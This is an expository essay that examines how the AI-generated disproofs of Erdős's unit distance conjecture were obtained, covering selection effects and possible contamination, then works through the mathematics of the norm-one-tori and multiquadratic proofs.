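The harness could have reached a disproof without a hint that the conjecture was false. A false conjecture has no correct proof, so a reliable referee would pass only a disproof, however many instances tried to prove Erdős right. A neutral prompt would slow the search but need not prevent success. It is therefore plausible that Mythos got no hint, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a few lines of the prompt.

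### What people chose

Anthropic's staff chose a problem that they knew a model could solve. If a model can solve one in a hundred famous open problems, a test on a hundred of them would produce about one success, but a test on just the one that a similar model has recently solved would have a good chance of succeeding. The Mythos runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would solve problems that are still open. Knowing that a solution exists also gives people a reason to keep trying after the first failures, though this effect was probably small because the runs took only a few hours.

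Solving a problem without seeing the answer is still an achievement, even if the problem was chosen after someone else had solved it. OpenAI also selected its result, since its researchers tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the most striking success. OpenAI's unsuccessful attempts were mostly on other problems, whereas any by Anthropic would have been on this one.

The number of runs is unknown. The accounts of them imply more than one success, because Mythos reached OpenAI's argument in some runs and a different one in others. If the staff's report is right, a single lucky run can't explain the result, but the success rate could still be almost anything. Two successes in four runs would make the disproof routine for this model, while two in a thousand would still be remarkable but would be due largely to the amount of computing and to a referee that could pick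 out the two.

People also chose which successful proof to publish. They released one that takes a different route from OpenAI's, although it proves less. This was a sensible way to show that Mythos had not copied, and the different route is more interesting to mathematicians who had already read OpenAI's proof. But because people selected the proof, it doesn't show how often Mythos's successful runs took a different route. Anthropic might have published the same proof even if nine out of ten of those runs had repeated OpenAI's argument.

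A person could also have improved the argument while writing it up, but the text suggests that nobody with Alpöge's training went over it closely. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* claims in its last step that log log d is at least about half of log log n, where d is the degree of the field. This is false for large n. If d were e^100, it would require 4.6 to be at least 52. The next sentence begins "More directly" and gives the correct inequality, with log log log n in place of log log n, so the theorem still holds. A section near the end, on which the theorem does not depend, infers an upper bound on the number of unit distances from a lower bound. A number theorist reshaping the argument would have noticed both errors. They look like the work of a language model that corrected itself without deleting its first attempt.

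Claude Opus 4.7, which prepared the file, could also have brought in outside information. The file's references are unusually exact, down to page 71 of Cassels's textbook for van der Corput's theorem. Mythos may have remembered them, or Opus 4.7 may have looked them up, since the reported block on internet access covered the runs but not necessarily the write-up. Even if Opus 4.7 had web access, it did not use OpenAI's proof.

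Human help is harder to rule out for the one-page proof. The Lean page calls it Alpöge's disproof, while Tao writes on What's new that the weaker bound "was later observed using the Mythos AI". Both descriptions can be true. A mathematician may have asked Mythos for a simpler argument, recognised a good one and cut it down to a page. But "using" could also cover a larger human part, and deciding what to leave out is a considerable share of the work in a proof this short. The longer, clumsier document is therefore better evidence of what the model can do by itself.

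### An attempt by outsiders

The closest thing to a replication used a different model. After OpenAI's announcement, Lin and colleagues at Google Research gave the unit distance problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro in their harness, Colosseum, with internet access disabled. They had no part in OpenAI's or Anthropic's work on the problem.

Judging by what is public about Anthropic's harness, Colosseum puts more effort into deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. It generates many candidate strategies in parallel, each with a list of the lemmas it needs and a test that could refute it. Reviewer instances attack every candidate. Other instances then each take a small random sample of the candidates, along with the objections to them, and merge it into a better proposal. This repeats until one proposal is left. A strategy moves on only when its remaining difficulties are precise enough to assign to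 separate sections of a proof. Further instances write these sections, and a final group of reviewers reads the whole proof. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject it, however many reviewers approve. The system also keeps a record of lemmas, references and failed approaches from one round to the next.

It went through 15 rounds of exploration on the unit distance problem and produced a 22-page draft, which is available on GitHub. The draft combines unramified towers of number fields with groups of relative units and aims at a bound of n^(1+ε) for an explicit positive ε. Lin and colleagues present this as an independent rediscovery of the central architecture of OpenAI's solution, but they write only that the draft is "pursuing" such a bound, not that it proves one. The run is therefore evidence about finding the strategy and not yet a second disproof of the o(1) form.

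Their comparison of the Gemini draft with OpenAI's proof is also only partly right. Both use towers, but OpenAI's proof takes its unit vectors from primes that split in CM fields, where relative units are too few to help, according to the model's own reasoning. The norm-one proof uses relative units over a tower. The Gemini draft, as described, therefore resembles the route Mythos found at least as closely as it resembles OpenAI's.

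A model from another company, reportedly also without web access, arrived at the same unusual pair of ingredients, which makes a leak less necessary to explain Mythos's result. Some of the doubts about Mythos apply here too. Google's researchers also knew that the conjecture was false when they chose it, and the case study describes one run without giving the wording of the problem or the number of other attempts. Anthropic's proof had been public for more than three months when the paper appeared in September, so the block on internet access matters here as well.

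Other groups can try a similar experiment, since Google has built the workflow into its Antigravity software as the Long Proof pattern. They will need to choose the model carefully, because the training data of any system trained after May 2026 may include OpenAI's proof, both Mythos proofs and the commentary on them. Blocking internet access would not remove the influence of that training data.

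## The published proof: unit vectors from units of number fields

Let θ be the fourth root of 2, about 1.189. The number 1 + iθ is a unit, because multiplying it by its mirror image 1 − iθ gives 1 + θ² = 1 + √2, which is a unit with reciprocal √2 − 1. Now divide 1 + iθ by its mirror image:

(1 + iθ)/(1 − iθ) = u + iv, where u = 2√2 − 3 and v = 2θ(√2 − 1).

A complex number and its mirror image have the same length, so their quotient has length 1 and u² + v² = 1. The unit vector (u, v) is about (−0.172, 0.985), and both its coordinates are algebraic integers. Only four unit vectors have ordinary integers as coordinates, and they point along the axes.

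The powers of (3 + 4i)/5 are also unit vectors, but their denominators are 5, 25, 125 and so on, and a point set that uses many of them needs an ever finer grid. Powers of u + iv never acquire a denominator. The square is

(33 − 24√2) + 4θ(7 − 5√2)i,

which is about (−0.941, −0.338). The higher powers and the negative powers are unit vectors of the same kind, and no two of them coincide. All the unit distances in *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* come from numbers like this.

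The other embeddings limit which powers of u + iv can be used. The field generated by θ has four embeddings, which send θ to θ, −θ, iθ and −iθ. The last two send √2 to −√2, so u becomes −5.83 and v becomes an imaginary number of size 5.74. The equation u² + v² = 1 still holds, since 33.97 − 32.97 = 1, but the coordinates now exceed 1 in size, and each further power makes them about 11.6 times larger. The point set contains only integers whose size stays below some bound in every embedding. If that bound is one million, only the −5th to 5th powers of u + iv qualify.

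Such a large window yields only eleven vectors because, with a single unit, the number of vectors grows only like the logarithm of the bound. With r independent units, one can choose r exponents separately, so the number grows like the r-th power of that logarithm. In the norm-one proof, r is a fixed fraction of the degree of the field, and the degree grows.

### Where the independent units come from

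Let K be a number field of degree d = r₁ + 2r₂, with r₁ ≥ 1 real embeddings and r₂ pairs of complex ones. Adding i gives a field K(i) of degree 2d with no real embeddings. By Dirichlet's theorem, K has r₁ + r₂ − 1 independent units and K(i) has d − 1.

The relative norm multiplies a unit of K(i) by its mirror image and so produces a unit of K. It reaches at least all the squares of units of K, because a unit that already lies in K is its own mirror image. The norm therefore accounts for r₁ + r₂ − 1 of the d − 1 independent units. What remains is a group of units with relative norm 1, and its rank is

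(d − 1) − (r₁ + r₂ − 1) = r₂.

In the example r₂ is 1, which is why there was one unit to take powers of. K must have both real and non-real embeddings. If all of them are real, r₂ is 0 and only roots of unity are left. If none is real, a solution of u² + v² = 1 does not correspond to a point on the ordinary circle.

The coordinates of a norm-one unit can have a 2 in the denominator. The field in the example contains (1 + i)/√2, which gives the unit vector (1/√2, 1/√2). The coordinate 1/√2 is not an algebraic integer, but its double, √2, is. The proof therefore works with pairs of algebraic integers a and b in K that satisfy a² + b² = 4, and halves the coordinates at the end.

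The absolute values of a norm-one unit measure its size. Under a real embedding of K, the unit lies on the circle and has absolute value 1. Each complex pair of K gives two absolute values that are reciprocals, e^y and e^(−y). In the example they are 11.57 and 0.086, so y is about 2.45. Each norm-one unit therefore has a list of r₂ numbers y, one for each complex pair, and multiplying two units adds their lists. The lists form a lattice in r₂-dimensional space. When every y is between −T and T, the integers a and b have size at most 2e^T in every embedding.

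### Counting the units

Let R be the volume of one cell of this lattice. The cube where every coordinate is between −T and T has volume (2T)^r₂, so one expects it to contain about (2T)^r₂/R lattice points. Van der Corput's theorem of 1936 guarantees at least T^r₂/R of them, provided that T^r₂/R is at least 2.

The theorem follows from a pigeonhole argument. Suppose the cube of half the width, which has volume T^r₂, has more than m times the volume R. If each piece of this smaller cube is moved into a single cell by a lattice translation, some point of the cell is covered at least m + 1 times. So m + 1 points of the smaller cube differ from one another by lattice vectors, and all these differences lie in the full cube. The guaranteed count is smaller than the expected count by a factor of 2^r₂, but the final gain outweighs any loss that is only exponential in d.

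If R were much larger, growing like d^d for instance, it would cancel the whole gain. Bounding R is the most technical part of the 13 pages. The argument uses the regulator of a field, which measures how sparse the lattice of all its units is. A page and a half of volume computations shows that R is at most a small factor times the ratio of the regulator of K(i) to the regulator of K.

Zimmert's theorem of 1981 takes care of the denominator: the regulator of K is at least 0.04. For the numerator, the analytic class number formula for a field of degree 2d without real embeddings reads

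class number × regulator = w · √|Δ| · κ / (2π)^d.

Here Δ is the discriminant, w is the number of roots of unity in the field, and κ is the field's average number of ideals per norm. Louboutin proved in 2001 that κ is at most (e · log|Δ| / (2(2d − 1)))^(2d − 1). If the root discriminant stays fixed as d grows, log|Δ| is proportional to d, so the bracketed expression stays below a constant and κ, like the other factors on the right, is at most exponential in d.

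A large class number does not weaken this argument, which is unusual in this subject. When the unit vectors come from primes that split, one has to divide their number by the class number. In the formula above, the class number appears beside the regulator, so a large class number would only make the regulator smaller and the units denser. The argument needs only that the class number is at least 1.

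R is therefore at most e^(C₁d) times a power of d, where C₁ depends only on the root discriminant. For the fields in the proof, C₁ is about 21.68.

### From units to a set of points

B(M) denotes the set of integers of K whose absolute value is at most M in every embedding. The point set consists of all points (x/2, y/2) with x and y in B(M), with one chosen real embedding applied to each coordinate. Distinct integers have distinct images, so the set has n = |B(M)|² points.

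Now take a point whose x and y both lie in the smaller set B(M/2), and add (a/2, b/2), where a and b come from a norm-one unit and also have size at most M/2. The new point is still in the set, because its x and y have size at most M. It lies exactly one unit from the old point because a² + b² = 4. Setting T = log(M/4) makes 2e^T equal to M/2, so every norm-one unit in the cube is small enough. If the cube contains N of them, then

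u(n) ≥ ½ · N · |B(M/2)|².

Dividing by n shows that the number of unit distances per point is at least N/2 times the ratio |B(M/2)|²/|B(M)|². The ratio appears because only points near the middle of the window serve as starting points. Estimating it requires an upper bound for |B(M)| and a lower bound for |B(M/2)|. A nonzero integer of K can't be small in every embedding at once, so the integers are well separated and B(M) has at most (2M + 1)^d elements. Van der Corput's theorem, applied to the integers this time, gives a lower bound for |B(M/2)| with the square root of the discriminant in the denominator.

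These two bounds are far apart. If the number of integers were proportional to the volume of the window, halving the radius would reduce the number of points by a factor of about 4^d, or e^(1.39d). The estimate in the proof allows for a reduction by a factor as large as e^(C₂d), with C₂ about 18.64. The difference doesn't affect the theorem as stated, because both factors are exponential in d.

### The fields

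The argument therefore needs infinitely many fields with the same root discriminant, at least one real embedding and many complex ones. It starts from the tower over Q(√D) described earlier, where D = 111,546,435 is the product of the eight primes from 3 to 23.

The tower over a real quadratic field never ends if the field's class group has more than 2 + 2√3 ≈ 5.46 independent classes of order 2 (the Golod–Shafarevich criterion), so six are enough. Gauss's genus theory gives a lower bound for this number from the number of primes that ramify. The proof uses only the eight primes that divide D, which gives a bound of six. But 2 also ramifies, because D leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, so the bound should be seven. The error is harmless because six is already enough. The smaller field with D = 9,699,690, the product of the first eight primes, would also have worked.

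Every field in this tower has only real embeddings, so r₂ is zero and the tower is useless as it stands. Adjoining the square root of √D, which is the fourth root of D, to each field fixes this. Half the embeddings of a field in the tower send √D to a positive number, and each of these extends to two real embeddings of the larger field. The other half send √D to a negative number, whose square roots are imaginary, so each extends to a complex pair. In the enlarged field, half of the d embeddings are therefore real and r₂ is d/4. The field in the opening example is a small case of this construction, with 2 in place of D and no tower. It has degree 4, with two real embeddings and one complex pair.

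The fourth root raises the root discriminant from about 21,000 to 4D^(3/4), or about 4.3 million. The new value is again the same for every field in the family, because the enlarged fields also form an unramified tower. Its logarithm, 15.28, accounts for most of both C₁ and C₂.

### The choice M = d²

Putting the pieces together gives two inequalities, the first up to terms of order log d:

log(u(n)/n) ≥ (d/4) · log T − (C₁ + C₂) · d,

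log n ≤ 2d · log(2M + 1).

They hold for any sufficiently large M. The norm-one proof sets M = d². Then T is about 2 log d, and (d/4) · log log d eventually exceeds any constant times d, whatever C₁ and C₂ happen to be. Since log n is about 4d log d, the exponent of u(n) exceeds 1 by about log log d/(16 log d). And log log n is close to log d, so

u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c · log log log n / log log n)

for infinitely many n, with any c below 1/16. (The write-up rounds generously and ends up with 1/192. The false inequality between log log d and log log n, which the next line of the text replaces, occurs in this last conversion.) As log log log n grows without limit, the extra term in the exponent exceeds C/log log n for every fixed C, and the uniform-constant form of Erdős's conjecture fails.

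The first inequality gives nothing until (1/4) · log T exceeds C₁ + C₂ = 40.32. With M = d², this requires a degree d with more than 2 · 10^69 digits.

### The faulty section and its repair

Section 7 of the document is a consistency check meant to show that the new point sets have only n^(1+o(1)) unit distances and so respect the upper bound of order n^(4/3). The argument is invalid because it divides the lower bound for log(u(n)/n) by log n and treats the result as an upper bound. The section also cites the fact that u(n) is at most the number of all pairs, which is true but far too weak to help. The main theorem needs only a lower bound and uses nothing from this section. The check was also unnecessary, because the n^(4/3) bound has been proved for all point sets.

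The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and the paper already contains the tools for a proper proof. Suppose two points of the set are one unit apart. Their difference has the form (a/2, b/2), with a² + b² = 4 in the plane and therefore also in K, so it comes from a norm-one unit. The sizes of a and b are at most 2M, so the logarithms y of that unit lie between −log(2M) and log(2M). Each point therefore has at most as many neighbours as there are such units.

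To count them, we cut the cube of possible logarithms into at most (2 log(2M) + 1)^(d/4) small cubes of side at most 1. If two units fall into the same small cube, their quotient is a norm-one unit whose a and b have size at most 2e in every embedding. By the separation of the integers, fewer than 12^d values of a are that small, and each goes with at most two values of b. Each small cube therefore holds at most 2 · 12^d units.

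With M = d², the logarithm of the total is (d/4) · log log d plus a multiple of d, which matches the lower bound to leading order. So these sets have n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, and 1/16 is the right constant for them. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for fields with only real embeddings, where at most 10(5Y + 1)^(d − 1) units have all their logarithms between −Y and Y. Section 7 lacks a bound like theirs.

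The repaired argument also shows that counting the unit distances in Mythos's point sets more carefully cannot give a stronger theorem. To improve the result with the same fields, one has to change M.

### A fixed M gives a fixed power of n

Neither C₁ nor C₂ depends on M, and nothing in the lemmas requires M to grow with d. So choose one very large number M, keep it, and let only the degree increase. T = log(M/4) is then a constant too. If it is large enough that (1/4) · log T exceeds C₁ + C₂, the first inequality makes log(u(n)/n) at least a positive constant times d. The second makes log n at most another constant times d. Their ratio stays above some δ > 0, and

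u(n) ≥ n^(1+δ)

for infinitely many n. This refutes the o(1) form of the conjecture as well, the one that OpenAI's proof refutes.

| | M = d² | M fixed |
|---|---|---|
| T | about 2 log d | constant |
| log n | about 4d log d | proportional to d |
| log(u(n)/n) | about (d/4) log log d | at least proportional to d |
| Gain in the exponent | tends to 0 | at least a constant δ |
| Form of the conjecture refuted | uniform-constant | both |

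The conditions in the lemmas are satisfied. Van der Corput's theorem requires T^(d/4) to be at least 2R, which for large d means that log T must exceed 4C₁, or about 87. This follows from the stricter requirement that log T exceed 4(C₁ + C₂), or about 161. Also, n tends to infinity with d, because B(M) grows exponentially in d once M exceeds the square root of the root discriminant.

The size of δ follows from the same two inequalities. For large T, log(2M + 1) is practically T, so the gain in the exponent is

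δ ≈ ((1/4) · log T − 40.32) / (2T).

The numerator grows very slowly with T and the denominator grows in proportion to it, so the best T comes soon after the numerator turns positive. Calculus gives log T ≈ 162.3, or T ≈ 3 · 10^70. At this T, δ = 1/(8T) ≈ 4 · 10^(−72). The corresponding M has about 10^70 digits, but the theorem requires only that M be a fixed number.

This formula also shows the problem with M = d². As d grows, T = log(M/4) passes through the best value once and keeps increasing, so the gain in the exponent rises briefly to about 4 · 10^(−72) and then falls back towards 0. The proof probably uses M = d² for convenience. If M grows with d, the log log d term outweighs all exponential losses without anyone having to work out C₁ or C₂. A fixed M requires only that both are constants, which the lemmas already state.

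The fixed choice also works for much smaller n. The leftover terms of order log d fall below the gain once the degree reaches a few hundred, when n has roughly 10^73 digits. With M = d², n needs more than 10^(10^69) digits before the inequality gives a nontrivial bound.

With a different M, the paper's lemmas therefore also settle the question about the true size of u(n) that its concluding remarks leave open.

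### Why δ is so small

A gain of 4 · 10^(−72) is tiny compared with the 0.014 that Sawin obtained for the exponent by OpenAI's method. Much of the difference comes from loose estimates, the largest being the loss of e^(18.64d) from halving the window. Anthropic's *An unconditional chain, not asserted* records an AI solver's work on the sum-product conjecture, which predicts that any finite set of numbers has either nearly as many different sums or nearly as many different products as its size allows. It contains a covering argument that gives a much smaller loss, by showing that doubling a symmetric convex window in k dimensions multiplies the number of lattice points in it by at most 5^k.

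To prove the bound, we choose as many lattice points in the large window as possible such that no two differ by a vector in the small window. Half-size copies of the small window centred on these points do not overlap, and they all fit into the small window enlarged by a factor of 2.5. This enlarged window has 5^k times the volume of each copy, so there are at most 5^k copies. Every other lattice point in the large window differs from one of the chosen points by a vector in the small window, which gives the bound.

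Applied to the integers of K, this reduces C₂ from 18.64 to log 25, about 3.22, and raises δ to about 2.5 · 10^(−45). C₁ also contains some slack. In simplifying Louboutin's bound the proof throws away a factor of about 4^d, and it drops another of 2^(d/4) from the estimate for R. Restoring them brings δ to about 10^(−42). (The proof also allows K up to 2d² roots of unity, although a field with a real embedding has only 1 and −1, but a power of d does not affect δ.)

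That is still tiny, mainly because the rank is d/4. The gain is T^(d/4), so T has to exceed the fourth power of the loss per dimension. A loss of e^40.3 per dimension therefore requires a T of about e^161, and T appears in the denominator of δ. The sum-product construction in the Anthropic document uses all the units of a field with only real embeddings, and their rank is d − 1. Its fields have a root discriminant of about 913, the regulator is at most e^(6d), and a T of about 2,000 is enough.

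T is a constant, as are both box sizes in the related construction by Bloom and colleagues, which also combines a box of integers with a box of units in a tower of fields. They make the size of the box of units a sufficiently large absolute constant, which is exactly the step missing from the norm-one proof. This produces sets for which the number of sums and the number of products both fall short of the conjectured number by a fixed power. Their sketch of an explicit version saves at least 8.7 · 10^(−7) in the exponent. Mythos's method is therefore not inherently limited to microscopic gains, though larger gains for unit distances would require better fields as well as tighter estimates.

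### Who noticed

Nobody seems to have pointed out in May 2026 that the norm-one proof yields a fixed power. Daniel Litt's verdict that the Mythos result was "a bit worse" than OpenAI's fits the theorem as stated, which is how commentators generally took it. In July, Tao observed on his blog, What's new, that adding class-field towers to the one-page proof restores the full power gain, but that proof is a different construction from the norm-one proof, which already uses towers.

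The possibility of a power gain from units had been public since 20 May, when OpenAI released its model's rewritten reasoning along with its own proof. The model mentions units on page 3 and returns to them on page 10, where it considers r independent units in a field of degree d and integers of size up to L. It writes that if r is proportional to d and L is not too large, the number of directions "can become a power of n". This is an outline of the fixed-M theorem, but it does not show that suitable units exist.

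On page 13 the model finds unit vectors that come from units of number fields. It takes a field F with only real embeddings and a quadratic extension in which exactly one of those embeddings becomes complex. The units of relative norm 1 over F then have a rank of about half the degree, and all of them lie on the unit circle in the complex embedding. The model also works out the gain for integers whose logarithm is about log d, a range that includes M = d². It finds that, if the units are not too large, the result would beat Erdős's exponent by a factor that grows like log log d, the same improvement as in Mythos's theorem.

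This is a much closer precedent for Mythos's route than the passage on page 3, and it weakens the argument that OpenAI's document would have been a poor hint. Anyone who had read page 13 would have known which units to look for and what they might achieve. Mythos's proof still uses different fields, since it adjoins i to a field that already has complex embeddings. It also proves that the units are dense enough, which page 13 leaves as a condition, using the class number formula and the bounds of Louboutin and Zimmert. The overlap does not show that Mythos saw the page, and the reported block on web access would have prevented it. But the case for independence now depends more on that block than the difference between the two finished proofs suggests.

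## The one-page proof with square roots of primes

The other proof linked to Mythos fits on one page and doesn't use class-field towers. It builds its number fields by adjoining i and the square roots of g different primes to the rational numbers. Such fields are called multiquadratic. Alpöge's version of the proof refutes the uniform-constant form of Erdős's conjecture. With a better choice of g, the same construction gives many more unit distances than the theorem in the norm-one paper.

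Tao calls this the Mythos construction in the 3 July post on What's new, while the Lean project credits Alpöge. They clearly mean the same argument, because the fields, the primes and the number of choices all agree. The project's entry in Lean's package index, *ErdosUnitDistance*, also names only Alpöge. Tao doesn't say who put the question to Mythos, and Kim Morrison, who wrote the Lean version, doesn't say in *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* where Alpöge got the idea, so it remains unknown how the mathematician and the model divided the work.

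The page existed by 11 June 2026, when Morrison formalised it, and probably by 26 May, when Douglas called Mythos's proof cute and simple.

Morrison remarks that Alpöge's page "deliberately trades the power gain for elementary inputs". The writer must have known that the power gain was available in order to give it up deliberately. The page also has much the same outline as OpenAI's proof. Both take their unit distances from primes that split in a field containing i and apply the pigeonhole principle to the class group. Alon and colleagues trace the ideas in OpenAI's proof, at least in retrospect, to Ellenberg and Venkatesh and to Golod and Shafarevich, among others. The one-page proof drops the towers of Golod and Shafarevich and keeps most of the rest. It may therefore have started as a simplification of OpenAI's argument, by Mythos or by Alpöge, so it is weaker evidence of independent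 discovery than the norm-one proof.

### The primes 13 and 5 in a small field

Tao explains the construction with the field Q(i, √3), where g = 1. B is the set of all a + bi + c√3 + di√3 with integers a, b, c and d. (B misses some algebraic integers of the field, such as (√3 + i)/2, but the proof needs only a lattice that is closed under multiplication.) Apart from mirror images, the field has two embeddings in the complex plane, one with √3 positive and one with √3 negative. Together they give each element of B two complex coordinates, which makes B a lattice in four real dimensions.

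As in Erdős's grid, the aim is to find many elements w for which w w̄ equals the same number m. Here w̄ is the mirror image of w, with −i in place of i. All these elements then have length √m in both embeddings. Take m = 13. The Gaussian integers give 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), so there are two choices for w, not counting multiplication by i. B offers two more, because

13 = (1 + 2i√3)(1 − 2i√3).

One could find this factorisation by trial, but that is hopeless in a field of degree 1,000. A calculation modulo 13 finds all four choices at once and works in every degree. Modulo 13, the square roots of −1 are 5 and −5, and those of 3 are 4 and −4. Replacing i by ±5 and √3 by ±4 turns an element of B into a number modulo 13 in four ways:

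1. a + 5b + 4c + 7d
2. a − 5b + 4c − 7d
3. a + 5b − 4c − 7d
4. a − 5b − 4c + 7d

The four values together determine a, b, c and d modulo 13. So B modulo 13 is isomorphic to a product of four copies of the field with 13 elements.

Taking the mirror image exchanges 5 and −5, so it exchanges value 1 with value 2, and value 3 with value 4. There are four ways to choose one value from each of these pairs. For each choice, the elements w for which both chosen values are 0 form a sublattice containing one in every 169 elements of B. If w₁ and w₂ lie in the same sublattice, then w₁ times the mirror image of w₂ has all four values equal to 0, the chosen two because of w₁ and the other two because of w₂, so 13 divides the product. The four sublattices contain 3 + 2i, 3 − 2i, 1 + 2i√3 and 1 − 2i√3 respectively.

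Modulo 5, −1 still has square roots, 2 and −2, but 3 has none. One has to go to the field with 25 elements, which contains a number β with β² = 3. Replacing √3 by β and i by ±2 gives two values in that field:

(a + 2b) + (c + 2d)β and (a − 2b) + (c − 2d)β.

Using −β adds no information. B modulo 5 therefore amounts to two copies of the 25-element field, which are mirror images of each other, and this leaves only two sublattices. One contains 1 + 2i and the other 1 − 2i, both already available in the Gaussian integers. (Tao's formulas for this example contain sign errors, and at one point the post has −1 where the primes should leave remainder 1 on division by 4.)

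For m = 65 the choices give 4 · 2 = 8 sublattices. One of them contains (1 + 2i)(1 + 2i√3), which is the point (1 − 4√3, 2 + 2√3), or about (−5.93, 5.46). In the other embedding it becomes about (7.93, −1.46). Its length is √65 in both embeddings.

At this size the extra square root brings no advantage. The Gaussian integers alone give four choices for 65, compared with eight in the larger field, but a suitable point set needs only roughly 65 points instead of 65² = 4,225. With 4,225 points, Erdős could have used 1105, which also gives eight choices in the Gaussian integers. The larger fields do better only when the number of square roots grows together with the number of primes.

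### Why the primes need not split completely

In general the field has degree D = 2^(g+1), and m is the product of t primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Because 3 is a square modulo 13, the prime 13 splits completely in Q(i, √3), meaning it splits into as many factors as the degree allows. With g square roots, a prime p splits completely only if all g adjoined primes are squares modulo p. Each is a square for about half of all p, so only about one prime in 2^g qualifies.

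Requiring complete splitting would give no improvement on the gain Erdős had in 1946. Even if the primes were as evenly distributed as one could hope, the t primes in m would have to reach a size T of around t · 2^g. By Tao's rough calculation, the gain in the exponent would be log 2/log T. Since log log n is also about log t + g log 2, which is log T, this gain would be log 2/log log n, the same as Erdős's.

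The multiquadratic proof allows incomplete splitting and uses every prime p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. This works because the field with p² elements contains a square root of every number modulo p, so no larger field is needed, however many roots are missing modulo p. B modulo p therefore consists of either D copies of the field with p elements or D/2 copies of the field with p² elements.

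The copies always come in mirror pairs, because −1 has two square roots modulo p and taking the mirror image exchanges them. In the worse case there are D/4 pairs, so there are 2^(D/4) ways to choose one copy from each. This is half as many binary choices per prime as complete splitting gives, but it allows the t primes to be the smallest available, of size about t log t, however many square roots the field contains.

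The choices for different primes are independent by the Chinese remainder theorem, so there are at least 2^(tD/4) sublattices Λ, each containing one in every m^(D/2) elements of B. For any two elements w₁ and w₂ of the same Λ, m divides w₁ times the mirror image of w₂.

### From a congruence to one common length

In Q(i, √3), each sublattice contains an element w with w w̄ = m. Bigger fields lack unique factorisation, so there may be no such element. Tao instead uses the weaker condition w w̄ ≡ 0 modulo m, which every w in Λ satisfies. Then w w̄ = am for some a in B. If w is short, a is small and has few possible values.

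Minkowski's theorem provides a short w. A lattice in D/2 complex dimensions whose cells have volume V contains a nonzero point with every coordinate at most (2/√π) · V^(1/D) in absolute value. For B the cell volume is 2^(gD/2) · (q₁ ⋯ q_g)^(D/4), where q₁, …, q_g are the adjoined primes. In Q(i, √3) this is 12. The cells of Λ are m^(D/2) times as large, so Λ contains a nonzero w for which a has absolute value at most

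A = (4/π) · 2^g · √(q₁ ⋯ q_g)

in every embedding. For √3 this bound is about 4.4, while the elements found above have a = 1.

The argument depends on the density of Λ. The multiples of m also satisfy the congruence, but only one in every m^D elements of B is a multiple of m. If Λ contained only these multiples, Minkowski's theorem would give a w of size about m instead of √m, and a could be as large as m.

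By the separation of algebraic integers, at most (2A + 1)^D elements of B have size at most A in every embedding. Some value of a therefore occurs, by the pigeonhole principle, for at least 2^(tD/4)/(2A + 1)^D of the sublattices. The short vectors for that a all satisfy w w̄ = am, so in each embedding they all have the same length.

The same vector could still lie in different sublattices. Tao omits the short argument that this happens rarely. Suppose w lies in two sublattices that differ in their choice for some mirror pair. Then w has the value 0 at both members of the pair, so w w̄ is divisible by the square of each of the two corresponding prime ideals. Since m is divisible by each only once, a must be divisible by both. Each such pair contributes a factor of at least 25 to the norm of a, which is at most A^D. If there are k such pairs, w lies in at most 2^k sublattices, and 2^k ≤ 25^k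 ≤ A^D.

The rest of the proof is the translation argument used for every construction of this type, applied to the elements of B in a window somewhat larger than the vectors w. Restricting the starting points to a window half as wide reduces their number by a factor of at most 5^D.

All the losses together are at most exponential in D · g log g, because the adjoined primes have size about g log g. The number of choices is 2^(tD/4). If g log g is much smaller than t, the losses don't matter, and nobody has to work out their constants. The number n of points satisfies log n ≈ (D/2) · t log t, so the gain in the exponent is about

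(log 2 · tD/4) / (D · t log t/2) = log 2/(2 log t) ≈ 0.35/log t.

Tao's post has 4 in place of 2 in the denominator. This is a slip in the division and affects only the constant.

### How many square roots to adjoin

The degree has cancelled out of the gain, which depends only on the number t of primes. But the degree does affect n, because log n ≈ 2^g · t log t and therefore

log log n ≈ 0.69g + log t.

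Adding square roots leaves the gain unchanged and makes n enormously larger, which helps because the conjecture allows only a smaller gain for larger n. If t is fixed and large enough for the losses to stay negligible, increasing g eventually brings the permitted gain C/log log n below 0.35/log t.

If g = A log t, where A is now a constant, the gain is about (0.24A + 0.35)/log log n. When 0.24A + 0.35 exceeds C, letting t grow refutes the conjecture for that C. 2^g has to exceed t even to beat Erdős's own constant, 0.69. For C = 10, A has to be a little over 40, and the degree grows like t^28. Morrison's Lean proof uses this choice of g, which is of order C log t, and a separate family of point sets for each C.

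Larger g gives more. If g is about (log t)², the gain is 0.29/√(log log n), so a single family of point sets defeats every C. Tao takes g to be a small multiple of t/log t. Then log log n is itself nearly as large as t, log log log n is about log t, and

u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c/log log log n)

for infinitely many n.

| Number of square roots g | log log n, roughly | Gain in the exponent, roughly |
|---|---|---|
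| fixed, at least 1 | log t | 0.35/log log n |
| A log t | (0.69A + 1) log t | (0.24A + 0.35)/log log n |
| (log t)² | 0.69 (log t)² | 0.29/√(log log n) |
| t/(log t)² | 0.69 t/(log t)² | 0.35/log log log n |

The last row uses slightly fewer square roots than Tao does. This makes the losses negligible compared with the number of choices, and log log log n is still about log t, so c can be any number below (log 2)/2.

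The method fails beyond t/log t because the product q₁ ⋯ q_g makes the lattice so sparse that the possible values of a outnumber the sublattices. The pigeonhole principle then no longer helps. The gain therefore still tends to 0, although extremely slowly, and this proof does not settle the o(1) form of the conjecture.

In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, Pohoata (2026) names the two ways of enlarging the construction. Horizontal amplification uses more primes, and vertical amplification raises the degree of the field so that each prime splits into more ideals. Pohoata's example is the polynomial Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of different odd primes. Its values are squares modulo each of these primes, and only about half of all remainders are squares. For whole numbers x and y up to N, Q can include about log N/log log N primes. This reduces the number of values from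 N² by a factor of N^(0.69/log log N), the same expression as for Erdős's grid. If Q stays fixed and the degree grows instead, the reduction becomes a fixed power. Tao adopted both terms and describes the Mythos construction as combining the two kinds of amplification.

### Alpöge's page in Lean

Tao rewrote the argument to avoid ideals as far as possible. The Lean version follows Alpöge's page and uses the class group. The repository includes a transcription of the page.

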